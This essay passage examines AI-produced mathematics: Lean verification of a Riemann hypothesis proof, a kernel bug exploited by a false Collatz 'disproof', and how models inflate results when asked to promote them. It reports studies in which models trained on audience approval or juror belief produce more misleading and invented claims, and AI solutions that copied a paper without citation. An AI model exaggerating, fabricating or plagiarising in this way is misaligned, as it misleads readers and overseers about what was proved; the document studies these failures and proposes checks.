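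A loop that publishes a readable paper alongside its Lean proof also has to check the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a prose proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. The theorem is then true, but the prose proof may be wrong. They argue that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written one.

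### A novice's proof of Conway's conjecture

Dan Abramov's project tests how far these checks can go when the person running the search can't judge the mathematics. The conjecture concerns "omnific integers", the whole numbers of Conway's system, some of which are infinitely large. Conway proposed that if $ab = cd$, then there are further integers $e, f, g, h$ such that

$$a = ef,\quad b = gh,\quad c = eg,\quad d = fh.$$

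This is familiar for ordinary whole numbers. The equation 10 × 21 = 6 × 35 holds because both sides multiply the same four factors, grouped as (2 × 5) × (3 × 7) on the left and (2 × 3) × (5 × 7) on the right. The hard part is showing that infinite numbers can be factored in the same way.

Before committing to the problem, Abramov asked Claude whether Lean could express the conjecture concisely, reasoning that otherwise nobody could be persuaded to look at a proof. The first attempts, which simply told the AI to solve the problem, failed. After Abramov had spent a month of free time on it, the models had produced a Lean proof.

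Abramov reports that the proof then passed the Palomar registry's mechanical tests, and that a few outside readers familiar with both Lean and the field said the formal statement seemed correct. The statement takes up lines 246 to 257 of a standalone file, so a reader also has to check the definitions it uses.

If the Lean statement correctly expresses the conjecture, then the conjecture is true unless the proof exploits a bug in Lean, regardless of Abramov's inexperience. The reading of the statement is a weaker check than Lean's check of the proof, because it rests on an opinion that the statement "seems correct" rather than a careful audit, and the definitions are less familiar than those in a problem about ordinary integers. Abramov invites people to refute the proof.

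Another outsider, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, went through the same process and found a gap in his proof. He had submitted a paper on magic squares, grids in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. It claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that a reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be correct but, instead of looking for the error, suggested formalizing the proof in Lean with AI agents.

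Lean accepted many of the steps, but the last one needed a claim that the 60-page manuscript had never proved. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials were not perfect squares and had wrongly reasoned as if their values could never be squares either. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of another polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square. Judges of prose proofs often miss this kind of unstated step at the hard part of an argument. Lean accepted the theorem only after Fukui wrote the missing claim down as an assumption, though it didn't identify the mistake.

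### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper. In the note, Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and considered it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. Nobody could vouch for the proof in the traditional way, by having read it.

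A day later, a joint statement certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four conditions that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

| Condition | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
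| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

Sutherland (2026) logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and reports that the code compiled without errors and depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on a large machine to go through the exported proof, a file of more than 60 gigabytes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

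The part that people had to read was tiny. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. The negative even numbers are exceptions because ζ is known to be zero there.

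Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells how the condition $s \neq 1$ came to be added. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction happens to give it one, about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project of David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who originally stated the Riemann hypothesis without an exception for $s = 1$. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if that arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, with $s = 1$ as a counterexample. The original wording would have worked only because the value happens not to be 0.

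The release also includes proofs of four other theorems, three of them about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no ready-made statements for those three, so readers had to check the wording in the release itself. Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines in all, including the list of axioms, though their meaning also depends on Mathlib's definitions.

Those definitions can be tested indirectly. According to Fukui, Sutherland used separate Lean proofs to connect the result to equivalent inequalities that don't mention zeros. In one, found by Guy Robin, the divisors of every integer $n > 5040$ add up to less than $e^{\gamma} n \ln \ln n$, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. A reader can understand this without knowing what the zeta function is. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the proof of equivalence would probably have failed.

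### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

DeMillo and Lipton think a proof like this is a dead end, though their paper, from the same month, doesn't discuss the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In it they revive an argument they made in 1979 with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process which formal verification can't replace. Their objections concern how problems are specified, the endless regress of checkers, and whether proofs nobody can read are useful.

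To show the difficulty of specification, DeMillo and Lipton cite Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, $V - E + F = 2$, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another century to define the solids for which the formula holds. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a model that writes its own definitions can produce a flawless proof about the wrong objects, and that mathematicians then waste days checking those definitions.

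Lean's supporters largely accept this. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no software can remove the problem. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a computer needs a formal version of the question, and someone must then check that version too. Eventually a person has to judge that a formal version means the same thing as the informal one.

The best reply is that this judgment takes much less work than checking the whole proof, and that people can make it before any proof exists. For the Riemann hypothesis, it meant reading about two dozen lines instead of 17 million. The Riemann hypothesis is also a counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's further prediction that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure.

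Their objection is still strong where Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard's post on Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 extra lines. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, because a wrong definition would probably have made a known theorem false. This evidence is missing for an open problem, because nobody knows beforehand whether the correct statement is true. A loop that writes its own formal statements therefore needs much more outside review than one that takes them from a public collection.

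The second objection is that a checker is also software, which someone must check. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. The independent checker nanoda accepted it too, which DeMillo and Lipton blame on "shared architectural blind spots". Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), disagrees in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, saying that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the design.

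The case still counts against relying on independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

Since then Lean has gained checkers with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent with set theory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that users must still trust the set theory itself, the official kernel that checked con-leche's proof, and the compiler and supporting software that run con-leche. The checker con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, removes most of the last risk, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to exist in both languages. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner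 (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

So the regress never quite ends, but a false proof would now have to exploit several different flaws at once. The kernel checks a proof whatever produced it, so DeMillo and Lipton are also wrong to include the language model among the things one must trust. Their fear that one hidden flaw could undermine a whole library is more serious, because a single false theorem lets Lean prove anything. But once someone finds the flaw, anyone can recheck the library, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Human refereeing has no equivalent, and Fukui recalls that a false lemma in an important paper by Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, went unnoticed for years after publication, until Voevodsky found it himself, because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments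 in detail.

The third objection would apply even if every statement and checker were perfect. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not. Mathematicians value proofs for ideas they can reuse, and they can't get those ideas from a proof they can't read.

That one bit can still be very useful. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof lets mathematicians drop the condition. A checked proof can also be a starting point for understanding. Within five days, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewriting of about 76,000 lines. Fukui describes a 265-page guide that followed and a proposal for a public collaboration to write a proof that people can read. The guide assumes 13 facts without proving them. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt".

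Lean can also help people with their own mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using it to improve research papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts (2026) are enthusiastic about large-scale formalization but not about rushing it. They warn that a poorly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

These replies work best for famous theorems. Dozens of people contributed their time and computers to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but there may be nobody willing to turn hundreds of proofs about obscure problems into ideas. As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton suggest that anyone who produces such proofs submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor, but a loop that runs without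 a mathematician would have nobody to send.

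## What happens when a model is told to promote a result

The promoter can draw attention to a proof that has passed by writing a title, an abstract, a summary for non-specialists, social media posts and press text, and by ranking the loop's results. A Lean certificate covers none of these, so a valid certificate for a small lemma can appear under a headline about a famous conjecture.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model was told to promote mathematical results. The closest evidence comes from medicine, politics, advertising and machine learning, and only some of it applies to mathematics.

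### One theorem, two announcements

An announcement can exaggerate a result's correctness, novelty, generality or importance, the machine's independence, or how often the system succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a mathematician called Marlow conjectured in 1987 that every network of points and edges has a "balanced" coloring with five colors. Earlier proofs cover networks in which no point has more than three edges. The loop now proves the case of up to four edges, provided the network has at least 1,000 points. Under the title "Marlow's conjecture for large networks with at most four edges per point", an accurate announcement might read:

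> A network has a balanced five-coloring if it has at least 1,000 points and no point has more than four edges. The previous limit was three edges, and the full conjecture remains open. The proof adapts a method from 2011. A literature search found no earlier proof of this case. A mathematician supplied the key lemma and a language model wrote the rest. Lean accepted the proof, and a second mathematician confirmed that the Lean statement matches the first sentence here. The system attempted 40 problems for a total of $12,000 and solved only this one.

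With instructions to attract attention, a promoter might instead choose the title "AI cracks 39-year-old mystery" and continue:

> Working entirely on its own, an AI system has solved Marlow's conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians since 1987. The computer-verified proof introduces a groundbreaking new method that could transform the design of communication networks. It cost just $300.

The table marks each change.

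| Claim | Accurate version | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lean accepted a proof of the special case, and a person compared the statements | "Computer-verified", as if this applied to the whole conjecture |
| Generality | At least 1,000 points, at most four edges per point | Every network |
| Novelty | Adapts a method from 2011 | "Groundbreaking new method" |
| Importance | The limit rises from three edges to four | Ends a "mystery" and "could transform" an industry |
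| Independence | A mathematician supplied the key lemma | "Entirely on its own" |
| Success rate | One problem out of 40, for $12,000 | "Just $300", with no mention of the other 39 |

Some of the inflated wording is true. The successful run cost $300, and Lean verified a proof. Nobody can refute "could transform". A fact-checker looking only for false sentences would catch the claims about generality and independence, and perhaps the one about novelty, but would miss the 39 failures because the announcement leaves them out.

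Novelty is hard to state accurately even with good intentions. Feng and colleagues describe their own classification of new Erdős solutions as an upper bound on novelty, since earlier solutions may still turn up. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without giving credit. They point out that mathematicians, as well as AI companies, have a reason to exaggerate how independently the AI worked, because mathematicians who overstate its part in their own work get more publicity.

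The success rate depends on how many problems the model was given. Leech and colleagues compare the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release with the roughly 4,000 that the company gave its model, a rate of about 9%. They add that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A headline about 372 solved problems would therefore exaggerate both the model's success rate and the generality of its results.

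### How models summarize and persuade

Models often broaden scientific findings even when nobody asks them to promote anything. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it applied to a whole category without any quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries by each of four newer models in the study had one.

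| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also had some of the models summarize full medical articles for which experts had written summaries. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. All these models are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

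Two of the three kinds of broadening matter little in mathematics. A theorem proved last year is still true today, so a change of tense is harmless, and few theorems lead to recommendations. But dropping a condition can do more damage in mathematics than in medicine. The theorem "every prime number above 2 is odd" becomes false without the words "above 2". In the Marlow example, leaving out the limit of four edges turns a theorem into an open conjecture.

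Models can also make research sound less original than it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six AI systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted conference papers that the systems could not have seen. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Usually it said that related work had already answered most of the question. The models made 43 claims that an earlier paper answered or nearly answered a question, and 34 of these were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

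An instruction to promote would push a model the other way, and nobody seems to have measured which tendency would be stronger. But Zyskind's results show that a model can make a correct judgment and still misrepresent it in prose. Readers therefore can't assume that an announcement reflects the evaluator's conclusion, even if the same model evaluated the result and wrote the announcement.

Models also tend to write more boldly than people. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, had a model write new abstracts for 8,485 machine learning papers in 30 styles, from cautious to visionary. Another model compared the strength of the claims, and in two-thirds of the styles they were stronger than in the human-written abstracts. That share depends on which styles the researchers chose, but they also found restrained styles much harder to produce.

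Published papers show a similar trend. Between 2015 and 2024, sensational language in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The gap with other fields widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became common. Mathematical writing may be more restrained to begin with, since Qiu and colleagues found weaker claims in the more theoretical parts of machine learning.

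Telling a model to persuade people is similar to telling it to promote a result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Models were most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence, 27% more so than when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

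The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If the same is true of mathematics, an announcement might get almost as much attention without false claims.

A post about a theorem should have less effect than the main experiments found, because they used conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But most adults know something about politics, while very few readers of a post can judge a theorem, so they may be easier to persuade.

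Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. But when it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it was about as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. A promoter can do the same with little effort by adding history, comparisons and possible applications to a theorem, none of which Lean has checked.

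### When attention decides what comes next

The loop can use its record of responses to choose how to word its next promotion, as well as which problem to work on next. If the record measures attention, the loop will learn to attract attention, whether or not that helps mathematics.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win the approval of a simulated audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred, and the model trained on the winners. Another model then checked for misleading content and found that it had become more frequent in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. A mathematical equivalent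 would be claiming a slightly better bound than the one in the proof.

For social media posts, one training method raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The paper's abstract describes Qwen's increase as 188.6% and omits Llama's decrease, though the main text includes both. The abstract is accurate, but it makes the finding look stronger and more consistent than it was.

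The effect was larger in a more recent experiment. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror, and the prosecutors earned a substantial reward only for raising the juror's belief in guilt. They had to rely on a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to spot. With a stubborn juror, the average number of these claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

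Invented claims were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that they had no persuasive benefit with human audiences. A model juror may be easier to fool than a person. The same model was both the juror and the auditor of the prosecutors' claims, so the exact counts are less certain.

The prosecutors also became worse at recognizing invented claims as training went on, so a promoter trained to attract attention would be bad at checking its own announcements. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

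A loop can drift towards exaggeration even if nobody retrains its model. Suppose it writes some announcements cautiously and some boldly, and the bold ones get $r$ times as much attention on average. If it chooses styles for the next round in proportion to the attention they received, the share $x_n$ of bold announcements after $n$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,r^n.$$

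If $r = 1.2$ and 10% of announcements are bold at the start, the bold share reaches 41% after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. These numbers are invented, but any lasting advantage for bold wording eventually has the same effect.

There is some evidence of such an advantage. Qiu and colleagues scored the boldness of real abstracts on a scale from about −5 to 5. After controlling for reviewers' ratings, subfield and year, they found that each extra point was associated with about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news and blogs, and two or three more tweets. Boldness had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings. Bold wording may mainly affect people who read only the abstract, but these are correlations, and the bolder papers may differ in other ways.

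Corrections could slow the drift if the record counted them against an announcement. But they take time, and an obscure result may never get any. A record that counts every angry comment as engagement could even reward exaggeration.

### Models as judges of importance

A promoter also has to decide which results to lead with, and a model's assessment of their importance can vary a great deal. In August 2026 OpenAI published results from its then-unreleased model Astra on ten major open problems. The blogger thezvi collected reactions, including some from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One copy of Fable wrote that any one of the results "would plausibly anchor a medal case", meaning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In at least one conversation, Fable called the release "the most important day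 in mathematics".

Other copies of Fable gave less favorable responses. When one user gave Fable only the list of problems and asked what process had produced it, its top suggestion was a fictional scenario about superhuman AI. Mathematicians Jared Duker Lichtman and Daniel Litt also commented on the results. Lichtman rejected the "most important day" description as hyperbole but took the results as evidence of rapid progress, and Litt called them "a big deal". Fable's praise was a poor guide even to its own abilities, since Levent Alpöge used it to solve five of the ten problems within a day.

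These are anecdotes, and most don't include the prompts. They are still a reason not to quote a single model's verdict as evidence that a result is important. A better method would be to ask many fresh copies of the model, without showing them the announcement, and publish the full range of answers.

Hiding the announcement matters because wording can affect judgments of importance as well as of proofs. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles from a British research assessment. ChatGPT gave slightly higher quality scores to abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt", by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Those articles may have been more original, but Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment with rewritten versions of 120 conference submissions. More assertive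 claims of novelty generally raised the scores from five model reviewers, and more cautious claims generally lowered them.

AI-made rankings can turn such opinions into impressive statistics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release apparently includes proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a list chosen by AI models. For individual results, they discuss significance, originality, practical use and follow-up work separately, which shows differences that a single score would hide. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously exclude them. Leech and colleagues call its significance "unprecedented if true", cite an opinion that its originality is "nothing much", and see no practical use. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later made much of the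 result obsolete.

Another option is to rank problems by how many papers mention them. Anyone can repeat the count, and a promoter can't quickly change it. But a count favors old problems in large fields, and how much people have discussed a problem may differ from how much its solution would matter. The rank also belongs to the problem, not the result, so the theorem about four edges would rank as high as Marlow's conjecture itself. A loop could use mention counts to choose problems for expert review, but it shouldn't use them to describe what it has proved.

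### Aletheia's two scales

Feng and colleagues propose grading autonomy and significance separately. They see a need for this because only a few experts can judge most research results, which lets exaggerated claims spread unchecked. Their autonomy scale has three levels:

- **H:** people produce the core mathematics, and AI plays a minor part, such as searching the literature.
- **C:** people and AI both make essential contributions.
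- **A:** AI produces the core mathematics without essential human help.

The significance scale runs from 0 to 4:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for an olympiad or a student exercise |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, at the standard of the top five general journals |
| 4 | A landmark breakthrough of generational importance |

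In February 2026 Feng and colleagues rated Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 as A0 and its solution to problem 1051 as A1. They gave A2 to a paper calculating certain constants in geometry, and gave none of their results a 3 or 4. The invented theorem about Marlow's conjecture would probably be C1, but its inflated announcement suggests something like A3.

The main advantage is that a high autonomy grade can no longer be mistaken for mathematical importance. But Level 2 is broad, since it covers most papers that professional mathematicians write. Feng and colleagues therefore warn the public not to take A2 to mean that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. They also insist that only experts in the relevant area can grade significance, so a promoter shouldn't do it. Even experts may have to guess at first. The papers that Feng and colleagues placed at Level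 2 were still submissions, and peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year.

The two grades don't cover correctness, generality or the success rate, and they give little detail about who did what. To record this, Feng and colleagues suggest a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the main contributions in order and links to the original prompts and outputs. The card for one paper shows that Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and that people then worked out the details and found simpler arguments. Readers could easily use this card to correct an announcement that said only "AI proves theorem".

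### A promoter that may state only checked claims

Removing the promoter would be simpler, but true results can go unread. Feng and colleagues found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realized it. Too much modesty can also do harm. Zyskind worries that researchers may abandon open questions because a model has made them sound old.

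Good exposition can help experts too. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the ten problems in OpenAI's August release, presumed the proof was right because it came with a Lean version. But he found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", and wanted to know why anyone would have tried that approach. A promoter that could explain the motivation would be useful.

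The difficulty is to get the explanation without the exaggeration. Simply telling the model to be accurate isn't enough, as Peters and Chin-Yee found. A safer design would limit the promoter to claims that someone or something has already checked:

1. Each check adds an entry to a record, with the exact claim, the kind of check, and who or what carried it out.
2. A fixed template opens the announcement with the theorem, what remains open, the human contribution and the number of attempts.
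3. The promoter explains the result and its background, using only entries in the record.
4. A different model or a person compares every sentence with the record and deletes any that lack support.

Zyskind tested a method similar to the template, in which a program built each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to begin with their judgment raised it only to 63%, because later sentences made the question sound partly answered again. The experiment corrected understatement, so it doesn't show whether a template can restrain a model that is told to promote a result.

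The entries need precise wording. For example, "A search found no earlier proof" must not become "the first proof", and "Lean accepted the special case" must keep the words "the special case". The promoter could also mislead by choosing only the flattering entries, so the template should require the unflattering ones, including every condition in the theorem and the number of problems the loop failed to solve.

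## Overstated claims about AI proofs, 2025 to 2026

Four times between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI or its staff announced mathematical results and then had to correct something. These cases show where exaggeration can enter between a result and its headline, and how much of the work behind a bad headline can be sound. But people made the announcements, so they aren't direct evidence of what an automated promoter would do. All four cases involve OpenAI partly because it published so much, and they don't show that its rivals are more careful.

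### October 2025: old solutions announced as new

The first case began with a literature search. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's list of Erdős problems and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a paper containing a solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

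OpenAI staff described this work in a series of posts on X, and the claim grew along the way. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order:

1. On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339, Bubeck wrote, by realizing that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier.
2. Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 others.
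3. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

Bubeck's post was accurate. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was also true, but a reader had to remember that Bloom's list can be out of date. Weil's version turned "listed as open" into "previously unsolved", which was false. A promoter could easily make the same change while shortening a summary.

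Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had only found papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, recalls that the objections came within hours. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck had also posted, more loosely, that GPT-5 had "found" solutions. He deleted that post the next day and said readers had misunderstood it. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

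The correction was quick because the claim was about a public list whose maintainer was reading the posts. Most areas of mathematics have no such list, so a false claim of novelty in those areas might go uncorrected until a specialist happened to see it.

ChatGPT's search had still found ten papers that the person who runs the website had missed. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of search. In at least two cases, a model had written a valid, original proof for an unsolved problem with little human help. Weil's sentence would therefore have been true of a couple of problems a few months later, though not of the ten in the post.

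### February 2026: First Proof

The next overstatement was much smaller and concerned correctness. Eleven mathematicians posed ten research questions in First Proof on February 5, 2026. They had already answered the questions but had not published the answers, and they gave everyone about a week to try them.

The organizers had tried the questions themselves on the public models ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. The ninth was less impressive because a nearly identical proof already existed. An archived copy of its author's website also had a sketch of a proof for the first question, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

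OpenAI posted ten attempts by an unreleased model on February 14, the day the organizers published their solutions. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said six had a high chance of being correct. The same day, mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five and said the answer to the second question, which the company had thought likely correct, was wrong. It credited the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis for the correction.

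One mistake in six is a good record for a first judgment of research-level proofs, and Pachocki had stated the claim as a belief. If the other five proofs are correct, the company's list had a precision of 83%. The organizers' models had a precision of 20% if one treats the models' own confidence as the verdict. Much of the difference must come from OpenAI's stronger model, but its staff also read the proofs, consulted experts and chose which to vouch for.

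How much the model did alone is harder to determine. First Proof's rules disallowed human mathematical input. OpenAI said its supervision was limited, but that staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, asked how anyone could judge the human and AI shares once people were involved.

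The number of attempts is unclear too. The model was still in training that week, and staff tried successive versions of it. It solved questions 9 and 10 first, later question 6, and two days after that question 4. Each new version gave the company another chance at a proof, so "five out of ten" doesn't mean the model would solve half of such questions on a single try. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* quotes Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as calling the exercise a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

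That headline went well beyond what OpenAI had claimed. The organizers had solved all ten "impossible" problems themselves, with proofs of at most five pages. A cautious announcement can still lead to exaggerated news coverage, and a loop that counted coverage as success would learn from the exaggerated version.

The organizers made the second round stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that they ran every system themselves, allowed no human input after the start, and hid the systems' identities from the referees. Thirty experts refereed 39 solutions, with at least two referees for each. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems with at most minor revisions needed. For two more problems, at least one solution took an approach that might work but needed substantial repair.

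AI did better on the carefully controlled test than on the earlier, chaotic one. The two scores aren't comparable, because the problems and models were different and the seven combines the successes of four systems. But the progress that OpenAI had been eager to announce in February was real.

The referees also found that several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without citing it. The solutions reused the paper's invented terms and even its labels for points. No test of correctness would catch this, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a human's submission like this for plagiarism.

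### August 2026: ten results and missing credit

Critics of OpenAI's next big announcement complained mainly about credit. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its model Astra. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The company said that, for these problems, there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

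Within a week, specialists disputed that sentence. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two of the results.

An OpenAI paper improved the best known upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with a thousand dimensions or more. Its proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as original. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said he and a collaborator had published that argument in 2016. He accused the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

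The second is about groups, which are collections of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of finite sets of objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, but he and his colleagues later found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio argued that those papers showed people were not stuck on the problem.

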